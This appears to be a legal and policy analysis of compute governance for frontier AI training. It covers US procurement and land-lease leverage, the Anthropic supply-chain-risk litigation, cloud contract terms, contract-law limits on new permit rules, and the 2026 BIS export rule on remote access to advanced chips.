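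Supporters can point out that very few companies make advanced chips, so governments could track new chips from the factory. An agreement that relied on registers and inspections of the largest sites would require less of governments than one that relied on locked chips, and they seem more likely to sign it, but it would also miss more. Uuk reports that the EU is seeking a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, but no worldwide permit for training exists.

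The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Must a developer tell anyone before a large run? | Must anyone approve it? | Can the state cut off the compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if it expects to exceed 10^25 operations and will offer the model in the EU, though notice may arrive after the run starts | No | Not under the AI Act, which lets the Commission restrict or recall models |
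| United Kingdom | No | No | Only through general powers over emergencies and some national-security deals |
| China | No general duty; registration applies to public services | No general permit; some projects need ethics approval | Yes in practice for most domestic sites, through ownership, funding and licences |

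## Contract rights over compute

The Chinese state can stop a training run in a data centre it owns or funds. The US government owns far less of the computing power that American developers use, but it has land that data-centre companies want, and it buys a great deal of AI. It can make review a condition of using that land or winning its AI contracts. Contracts can also hinder review, because developers sign multi-year leases and a new rule may take effect partway through one.

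### What a landlord or a buyer may ask for

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), steel companies sued over a minimum wage that the Labor Department had set for federal suppliers. The Supreme Court threw out the suit, reasoning that the government, like a private business, may choose "those with whom it will deal" and fix the terms of its purchases. Congress has since added procedures such as open competition, but a company still has no general right to sell to the government or rent government land.

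President Biden tried to use this power over frontier training in the last week of his term. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), required the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites on their land where companies could build data centres able to train a frontier model. The winning companies could own the data centres, but would pay market value for the land and cover the government's costs.

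Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned and propose security measures, including rules on who could enter. The lease would require them to meet federal standards for protecting model weights. They would also have to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, on evaluating models for national-security and other significant risks. This requirement covered any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", so a company that had trained a model elsewhere would expose it to evaluation by running it there.

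Tenants would disclose their investors and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on security grounds. They would also take part in regular assessments of their models and offer the government access to the models on terms no worse than market rates.

These leases would have gone further than the law, since no American statute requires developers to submit their models to federal evaluation. But they would not have amounted to training permits. The memorandum was meant "to facilitate" evaluations, and the order set no consequences for a model that did badly and gave no one the power to forbid a particular training run. The departments could also omit terms they thought did not serve national security or the public interest.

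President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). The replacement order offers qualifying projects loans, grants and tax incentives (Ballotpedia, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). It is meant to get data centres built quickly, not to govern what their tenants train. A department that leases out land could still ask for evaluations, because its power to do so comes from owning the land, but the president no longer directs it to.

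The Trump administration has used its leverage as a buyer to remove restrictions set by AI developers. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (now calling itself the Department of War), ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". The government then proposed new terms for the AI tools it buys, which the law firm HSF Kramer describes as giving the government free rein over how it uses those tools. The terms were still a proposal in late June.

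A later administration could use the same kind of clause to demand more review, for example by requiring suppliers to let auditors examine their training runs. Arnold & Porter warned that the September accord's audit commitments could appear in procurement terms in this way.

### Conditions that reach too far

In 2003 Congress offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court sided with them six to two. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished a condition that defines what the government is paying for from one that uses the money to control speech outside the programme. He admitted the line was hard to draw, since officials can always define a programme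 to include the condition they want.

The Energy Department could therefore require a developer that uses its machines to hand over safety tests of the model it trains on them. It could not make the developer endorse the administration's AI policy, or stop it from publishing criticism based on work done elsewhere. The evaluation term in Biden's order appears to pass this test because it concerned models at the site and did not require anyone to express an opinion.

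States face a further limit when they attach conditions to what they sell. A state that buys or sells in a market is largely free of the dormant Commerce Clause, so it may favour its own residents as customers. Alaska offered 49 million board feet of timber on condition that the buyer partly process the wood in Alaska, and a company that shipped logs to Japan sued. Alaska lost in *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984). Four justices reasoned that a state may choose its buyers but may not control what they do with the goods afterwards, in a market where the state isn't selling anything, but no majority endorsed that reasoning.

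If California opens its public cluster, CalCompute, it could probably reserve machine time for Californians. It would have trouble requiring those users to run their finished models only in Californian data centres, much as Alaska did when it required buyers of state timber to process it in Alaska. Requiring a safety test before the project ends would be easier to defend, because it concerns the use of the state's own machines. Congress and federal agencies do not face this limit.

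### Anthropic and the Department of War

Two lawsuits in 2026 tested the limits of what a buyer can do when a supplier refuses its terms. In July 2025, Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

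The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes months of polite emails in which Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

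Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers to "any person", as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

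Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Nobody disputed that the department could pick another supplier, but Lin held that a government-wide ban and a boycott by private contractors were an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power". That ruled out the more lenient test for dropping a contractor, which weighs the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its own affairs. She added that Anthropic would have won on that test too.

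Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Section 3252 did not authorise a boycott. The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after Hegseth announced the result. The same official emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the 2018 Act, upholding the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In April it had refused to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the question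 is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating its design, even with good intentions.

Katsas also rejected the free-speech claim. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports his conclusion that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the Act to address threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation.

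The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the measures she struck down went well beyond the surviving designation, which only keeps Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for it. The courts do differ about motive, and they emphasised different facts. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see or alter a model once the department had it. The majority relied on what the company could do during training and on occasions when Claude had refused government requests. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had resolved those problems. One of them, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model.

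The best argument for the government came from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a group that supports Trump's agenda. It argued that a vendor able to withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a less convincing reason to designate the company a risk, which the department did not need to do to end a contract. A taxpayers' foundation, TPAF (2026), told the appeals court that the department was imposing unconstitutional conditions outside the contract, and cited the AIDS-funding case. This argument fits Hegseth's boycott well, but it fits the dispute over usage terms less well because those terms governed the product the department was buying.

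Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Lin's permanent injunction against the other measures remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

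If the department now insisted on inspecting how its suppliers train their models, it could certainly refuse to buy from a developer that said no. After the appeals court's ruling, it might also exclude that developer under the 2018 Act by arguing that hidden training choices could change how the model works. Under Lin's ruling, it could not order defence contractors to stop using the developer in their civilian business. The Act also covers cloud services, so a compute provider that reserved the right to suspend the department's computing jobs might face the same treatment as Anthropic.

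### What cloud companies' own terms allow

A compute provider can restrict training by contract without any new law. The standard online terms that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google published in 2025 all allowed the provider to suspend service, but differed in how much weight a government's wishes carried.

| Provider | Examples of forbidden uses | When it may suspend a customer | If a government is involved |
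|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Illegal or fraudulent activity; attacks on systems | At once, on notice, if the use is a security risk or could expose someone to liability | May end the agreement to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities" |
| Microsoft Azure | Anything a law or government order prohibits; mining cryptocurrency without approval | After reasonable notice, or at once if it thinks that necessary | May change or end a service where a government requirement causes it hardship |
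| Google Cloud | Illegal activity; mining cryptocurrency without approval | If the customer does not correct a violation within 24 hours | May suspend at once if it reasonably believes the law requires it |

None of these terms mentioned the size of a training run. Adding a term that did would be simple, because the cryptocurrency clauses already require customers to get approval for one kind of computation. A similar clause for runs above 10^26 operations would amount to an access review created entirely by contract.

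The standard terms are weakest on audits. Amazon could investigate suspected violations, but none of the three agreements gave the provider a general right to read a customer's code or training data. A provider can sometimes act against a customer without such a right. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli defence ministry unit after press reports that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. Export rules give providers more reason to question customers. A legal briefing published by Mondaq advises data centres that host other people's chips to find out who uses them and for what purpose.

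If an official asked a provider to refuse a training run, the provider usually could. Private companies have no general duty to rent out chips, so they can turn away a new customer without giving a reason. Amazon's terms allow it to suspend an existing customer at an official's request, whereas Google would need to believe that the law required the suspension. A developer with a lease worth billions would probably have negotiated narrower terms.

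A cloud provider's reason for refusing a customer can be unclear. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables, Senator Joe Lieberman's staff contacted Amazon, which soon stopped hosting the site. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service and denied that the government inquiry was the reason.

The First Amendment restrains the official in such a case, though not the company. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the association sue a New York regulator it accused of pressing insurers to drop it because of its advocacy. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it to suppress someone else's speech. A developer that lost its chips after such a threat would have a good claim if officials acted because they disliked its views, but a much weaker one if they were worried about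 the size of its training run.

### When a new rule meets a signed contract

Any rule on training will affect existing contracts. The Contracts Clause of the Constitution forbids states to pass a law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". It also applies to cities and counties, but not to Congress. The Supreme Court has mostly read it narrowly for ninety years.

During the Depression, Minnesota let courts give homeowners up to two more years to save their houses from foreclosure, whatever their mortgages said. The Supreme Court upheld the law 5–4 in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934). The majority stressed that there was an emergency, that the relief was temporary, and that the Blaisdells had to pay $40 a month in the meantime.

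The Court later stopped requiring an emergency. In *Energy Reserves Group v. Kansas Power & Light* (1983), it upheld a Kansas cap on the price of natural gas under contracts that would have let the price rise. The supplier worked in a heavily regulated industry and had signed contracts expressly subject to present and future law, so it could hardly have expected to escape price controls.

*Sveen v. Melin* (2018) gives the current test. Courts first ask whether the law substantially impairs the contract, considering how far it undermines the bargain, what the parties could reasonably expect, and whether they can protect or restore their rights. If the impairment is substantial, the law must be an appropriate and reasonable way to advance a significant and legitimate public purpose. In *Sveen*, a Minnesota man had named his wife as the beneficiary of his life insurance, and a later state law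 automatically cancelled such choices on divorce. Eight justices upheld the law at the first step because he could have restored his former wife as beneficiary by sending in a form.

Refusing a developer a state permit disrupts its compute contract more than requiring it to file an adequate security plan, because no filing can restore the bargain after a refusal. But preventing mass casualties is clearly a legitimate purpose, and judges usually defer to the legislature when a law affects private contracts, so courts would most likely uphold the rule.

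A narrow rule that took effect without warning would be more likely to be struck down. In *Allied Structural Steel v. Spannaus* (1978), the Court struck down a Minnesota pension law that imposed sudden, retroactive costs on a small number of employers. A threshold of 10^26 operations also affects few companies. A state could reduce the risk by exempting training runs already under way or by giving companies time to apply. The November export rule, for example, gives some existing data centres 90 days to obtain licences, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

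If Congress passed the permit rule, a developer could not use the Contracts Clause and would have to claim a taking or a denial of due process. *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) makes the takings claim difficult for a developer that rents computing power. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, so a customer could not get the steel it had a valuable contract to buy. The Supreme Court denied the customer compensation because the government had frustrated the contract without taking it over.

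The government can owe damages when a change in the law breaks its own contracts. In the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by agreeing to let the buyers count "goodwill" towards the capital they had to hold. Congress restricted this in 1989, and several buyers could no longer meet the capital rules. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the government had to pay damages. Congress was free to change the rules, but the government had promised to bear the cost if it did.

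If the Energy Department leased a site and promised the tenant no new federal review of its training for ten years, Congress could still require a permit, and the tenant would have to comply. The tenant could then sue for what the broken promise cost it. Without such a promise, the tenant would normally get nothing, since the government does not owe damages just because a general law makes one of its contracts less valuable. A developer that rents from a private cloud company could not rely on *Winstar* either, because the government made that developer no promise.

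### A five-year lease and a new permit rule

For most developers, the wording of the lease will therefore matter more than the Constitution. Suppose a developer leases 32,000 H100s for five years at $2 per chip-hour. The rent is about $561 million a year, or $2.8 billion in all. At the end of the second year, a new rule requires a permit for any training run above 10^26 operations. The agency takes 120 days to decide on the developer's next run and then denies the permit.

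A change-in-law clause decides who pays when new legislation makes a contract harder or less useful to perform. Three possible clauses would divide the loss very differently:

| What the lease says | Developer's rent during the 120 days | What the developer owes after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays in full whatever the law does | $184 million | $1.5 billion over the rest of the lease |
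| The developer pays in full, but may end the lease after a refusal for a fee of one year's rent | $184 million | $561 million |
| Rent stops after 30 days of legal delay, and either side may end the lease after a refusal | $46 million | Nothing |

The developer would lose less than $1.7 billion under the first clause, because it could still use the chips to run finished models or train smaller ones. Under the third clause, the owner loses $138 million during the wait and then has to find another tenant. An owner that borrowed to build the site may be unable to accept those terms. Dechert warns lenders that licensing problems can reduce a data centre's revenue and the value of its collateral, so lenders have good reason to press for the first clause.

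If the lease did not mention changes in the law, the developer would have to argue that the permit rule had destroyed the purpose of the contract, and it would probably lose. In August 1941 a dealer named Murphy took a five-year lease on a site in Beverly Hills for the sole purpose of selling new cars. A few months later the government halted new car sales because of the war, then allowed some to resume, and Murphy left. The California Supreme Court held in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944) that he still owed the rent. The court reasoned that the site was still valuable, that the government had only restricted his business, and that a car dealer could have foreseen wartime controls.

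A developer that signs a lease today can foresee permit rules, since Sanders and Casar have already published a bill. Its best protection is a detailed change-in-law clause. But such a clause would also weaken a Contracts Clause claim against a state, because after *Energy Reserves* the developer could hardly argue that it hadn't expected the law to change.

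## Export licences for rented compute, 2022 to 2026

Some data-centre operators already face a new licence requirement partway through a lease. If an operator in Norway was renting 5,000 Nvidia H100s to a Chinese developer when the American export rule of November 2026 came out, the operator has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence from BIS. The requirement applies even though the chips have not moved and neither company is American.

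BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its regulations cover goods, software and technology. A company may need a licence to export an item from the United States, to re-export it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country. A transfer can be a change in who uses the item or what they use it for. BIS also claims authority over many chips that never enter the United States, such as H100s made in Taiwan, because their makers rely on American technology. These rules do not clearly cover a company that leaves its chips where they are and sells time on them.

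### From selling chips to renting them out

BIS issued its first general restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The same package required licences for items going into Chinese supercomputers, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*. That control depended on how the buyer would use an item, so it could cover an ordinary part that otherwise needed no licence, but only if the supercomputer was located in China.

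A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the package in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It began to measure chips by total processing performance (TPP). It also required a licence to send advanced chips to most other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. Group D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

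A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore no longer buy the chips without a licence, but it seemed free to rent them. BIS had advised in 2009 that a provider of computing capacity does not ship anything to its customer and so falls outside the export regulations. The National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, and that data centres there rented capacity to Chinese companies. Smugglers probably took some of the chips on to China, although the article notes that there was little reason to do so while renting appeared to be legal.

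The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies, small orders and approved data centres. It also controlled the weights of the largest closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). That would have limited cloud services indirectly, because a provider that trained such a model for a Chinese company could have needed a licence to hand it over.

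In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and allied governments protested. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), some of the rule's provisions restated older guidance, and companies could not be sure which provisions were still valid. BIS had to clarify that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence to receive the chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports.

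BIS did regulate remote access in one situation, the licensed sale of certain advanced chips to China. Licence conditions set in January 2026 and printed in the Federal Register required the buyer to screen its own customers so that barred parties could not use the chips remotely. This requirement applied only to sales that already needed a licence.

Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to chips through cloud services. BIS argued for the bill and the House passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law.

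### What the November rule requires

BIS went ahead without the statute. In mid-November it released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented on it. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) explains that agencies usually issue such rules only when waiting would cause harm. BIS has more freedom than most agencies because the 2018 Act exempts it from the normal duty to consult first. It will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and can still amend the rule.

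The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is odd wording for an agency presenting its own rule, and WilmerHale reads it as a sign that the administration disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

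The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre in any foreign country if the sender knows that it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to covered companies. A covered company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of all the chips those companies can use.

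An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites, because the count includes "linked data centres". These share resources and workloads as one system, and a digital link is enough to qualify. Indirect access also counts, so if a French company trains a model for a Chinese one, the operator must treat the chips as serving the Chinese company. Holland & Knight quote a passage that also mentions customers "providing SI models to" a covered company. Read literally, that could include a French developer that trains a model for its own business and later supplies it to a Chinese customer.

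In export law, "knowledge" of a forbidden use includes awareness that one is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects a chip supplier to obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

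BIS has little direct access to the books of a cloud company in Malaysia, so this arrangement relies on the company's chip suppliers. The company will want more American chips, and the suppliers have a great deal to lose by breaking American law. But a supplier sees only the records its customer chooses to show it, so a shell company that deceives the data centre will probably deceive the supplier as well.

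The licensing duty continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips to serve local banks and later rents most of them to a Chinese developer, the operator itself needs permission from BIS, even if another company imported the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier shipping chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in advance.

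As an exception, exporters do not need a licence for computing power that covered companies use only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content, as on a shopping site or social media feed. They must still report the arrangement. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exception does not cover systems that incorporate generative models. So a Chinese video company could rent thousands of chips to choose which clips to show, but not to write captions for them. The same chips can do both jobs, so an operator that does not look at its customer's code has to infer which one they are doing.

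BIS reviews all other applications case by case, so a Chinese customer does not face an automatic refusal. Data centres that already provided "significant" capacity to covered companies must get a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS appears to mean the 12 million threshold.

BIS can also send an individual company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence to send specified items to certain people or places. BIS used one in August 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China, weeks before the October rule. The new provision covers shipments with an unacceptable risk of being put to the restricted data-centre use. Such letters let BIS respond quickly to a suspicious buyer, but the company's competitors may never learn what the letter required.

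### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for both. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by the chip's TPP of 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 H100s exceed it. The same calculation in the National Law Review article gives 334 B200s or 223 B300s, which are newer Nvidia chips.

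At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need 386 days to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for notification. In 90 days they would complete 2.3 × 10^24 operations, about 1/43 of a training run of 10^26 operations.

That is far below the frontier but still useful to a developer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported spending 2.8 million chip-hours on its V3 model of December 2024, using H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A group of 758 H800s would provide that many hours in about five months. A covered company that stays just below the threshold can therefore train a capable model if it trains efficiently and can wait several months.

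A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators, none of which would exceed the threshold alone. If the customer joined the ten sites for a single training run, they would arguably become linked data centres, but no operator would know this unless it asked where else the customer was renting. The rule also seems to add together the chips used by different covered companies, so eight unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each in the same building would put the operator above the threshold.

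The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders had allowed each customer to receive chips totalling 26,900,000 TPP per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The new threshold is less than half of that, but it applies to all the capacity that a data centre provides to covered companies, regardless of when the chips arrived.

In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Its threshold of 758 H100s is far lower, equivalent to about 1.1 megawatts at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

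### Data centres inside the United States

The rule does not cover compute rented from a data centre in the United States. Nobody has exported a chip that sits in Virginia, and a transfer within a country counts only if the country is foreign. Applied to a few cases, the end-use control works like this:

| Arrangement | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Norway | Yes |
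| A French company uses 5,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes |
| A Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s at a site in Norway | No, because they total 9.5 million TPP |
| An American developer rents 32,000 H100s in Norway for a model it will supply only to Americans | No |
| A Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia | No |

The last row is the strangest because it means that the United States restricts a Chinese developer's use of American chips everywhere except within its own borders. Other export rules still apply there, such as those against helping foreign weapons programmes. But the customer checks that the Commerce Department proposed for American cloud companies in 2024 never took effect, so a provider in Virginia has no general duty to find out whether a customer has a Chinese parent company.

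There is some reason to treat the two places differently. American officials can subpoena a provider in Virginia and reach it quickly if they want a customer cut off. They have much less influence over an operator in Johor. However, those powers are useful only after somebody has noticed the customer.

The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights might have covered some of these cases, because sending a very large closed model from Virginia to a developer in Beijing would have been an export of its weights. The November rule formally removed that control and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

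The licence requirement hardly affects American developers, wherever they train, because it depends on who ultimately uses the computing power. Above the threshold, the size of a training run makes no difference. The requirement does apply to American operators. A Microsoft data centre in Norway needs permission to serve a large Chinese customer, just as a Norwegian-owned one does.

### Five countries and the Megaspeed case

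A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than most to reach forbidden users. When reviewing applications, it will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials, according to another National Law Review (2026) article. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, though the rule's summary lists only the other five countries.

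No licence is necessary if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on what it shipped and to whom. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. The exemption has a security advantage because BIS can hold the American owner responsible, but the five governments may well see it as a favour to American business. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list and has threatened to impose import restrictions on those that tolerate evasion.

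The rule came out amid controversy over Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that has bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American officials have investigated whether it helped Chinese companies get around the export controls. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, writes that the government reportedly wanted to put the company on a restricted list. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

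Even if Nvidia was right, that would not settle the matter, because an inspector who finds every chip in its data-centre rack can rule out smuggling but not use of the chips over the internet by engineers in Beijing. Until November, such remote use seemed to be lawful. The Megaspeed case therefore illustrates why someone would want a rule on remote access, whatever the company did. The summary of the rule does not mention Megaspeed, so any influence the case had on the drafters is a guess.

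The rule also restricts a third route, in which a Chinese company designs its own AI chip and has a foreign factory make it, by giving factories fewer ways to show that such a chip does not need a licence. Holland & Knight warn that the rule will also immediately disrupt chip designers headquartered in Israel unless BIS has already approved them.

### Whether the 2018 Act covers a service

The Bureau of Industry and Security summarised its legal powers in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), another rule from the same month. The 2018 Act lets the bureau regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers "of items", restrict them for end uses that threaten national security, and take other action necessary to carry out the Act. The summary does not mention selling computing time as a service.

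The government responds that it is still controlling hardware. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS cites: faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and shifts in the military balance. These dangers explain why BIS wants the power but do not show that the law grants it. The legal argument is stronger for some parts of the rule than for others.

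The legal case for requiring a licence is strongest for new shipments. If a supplier sends chips to Norway knowing that the buyer will rent them to a Chinese developer, the transaction involves both an exported item and a forbidden end use, which export law has long combined. The 2022 control on Chinese supercomputers worked the same way.

An operator that changes customers is a harder case. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, which fits the usual definition. A critic could reply that the operator still has the same chips, and that they do the same arithmetic as before. If a new customer logging in counts as a transfer, the 2009 advice was wrong for every cloud company that serves foreigners, yet BIS has not withdrawn that advice for cloud computing in general.

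The government's position is weakest for an operator that was already serving a Chinese customer on 19 November and continues to do so, because nothing is shipped and the use does not change. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not specify which prohibition the operator would violate without the 90-day licence. BIS can probably still make the operator comply, because it can refuse licences for the operator's next order of chips. The 90-day deadline is therefore more a threat to future exports than a ban on the present service.

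BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the new power, and then issued a rule even though the bill had not become law. A court might treat this as evidence that the 2018 Act doesn't authorise the rule. That evidence would not be conclusive, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, and bills fail for many reasons. Judges have also usually given the executive more room on national security than on domestic regulation.

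A company would struggle to get the question before a judge. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's work from the judicial review that normally applies to federal agencies, so the company would have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers or had violated the Constitution. It could also wait for BIS to penalise it and contest the rule then. Few operators that depend on BIS for their next chip shipment will want to do either.

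### Did the 2023 rule already cover renting?

In the introduction to the November rule, BIS states that its 2023 control on chips "for an entity" from a covered country had always covered both chips delivered to such a company and chips sent to a foreign data centre where it was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total compute. This interpretation surprised export lawyers. BIS adds that companies that violated the requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

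The older control, as BIS now reads it, uses a different measure from the new one. In the table's third case, the Chinese company uses 600 of the site's 1,000 chips, so the older control would apply but the new one does not. If a Chinese company rents 5,000 chips at a site with 100,000, only the new control applies.

The word "for" can mean "on behalf of", and a supplier that built a data centre to a Chinese company's order, with that company as its only tenant, might have guessed that it was taking a risk. The rest of BIS's claim is harder to accept, because nothing in the words "for an entity" suggests a 50 percent threshold. BIS had also published advice that computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, both of which weigh against that claim. Morrison Foerster call the assertions about past arrangements contestable, and the National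 Law Review article treats them as an attempt to make the ban retroactive.

Wilful violations of the 2018 Act can lead to up to 20 years in prison, and lesser ones can lead to heavy fines. The Constitution requires the government to give fair notice before it punishes anyone. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its indecency policy only after the programmes aired. A data-centre company that relied on BIS's earlier advice would have a similar defence for anything it did before November 2026.

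But the company has to decide now whether to disclose a possible violation. If it reports itself, it may admit to a violation that BIS could never have proved. If it keeps quiet and a court later agrees with BIS, the penalty will probably be larger. Chip suppliers face the same choice but know less about who was using the data centres they equipped.

### Remote access in the defence bill

Congress could use the annual defence bill to end the dispute over BIS's authority, at least for the future. The proposal that Lau and colleagues reported in November would go beyond confirming the rule and permanently bar China from remote access to the most advanced chips. That would leave BIS little or no room to grant licences case by case, and a later administration could not drop the bar as the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule.

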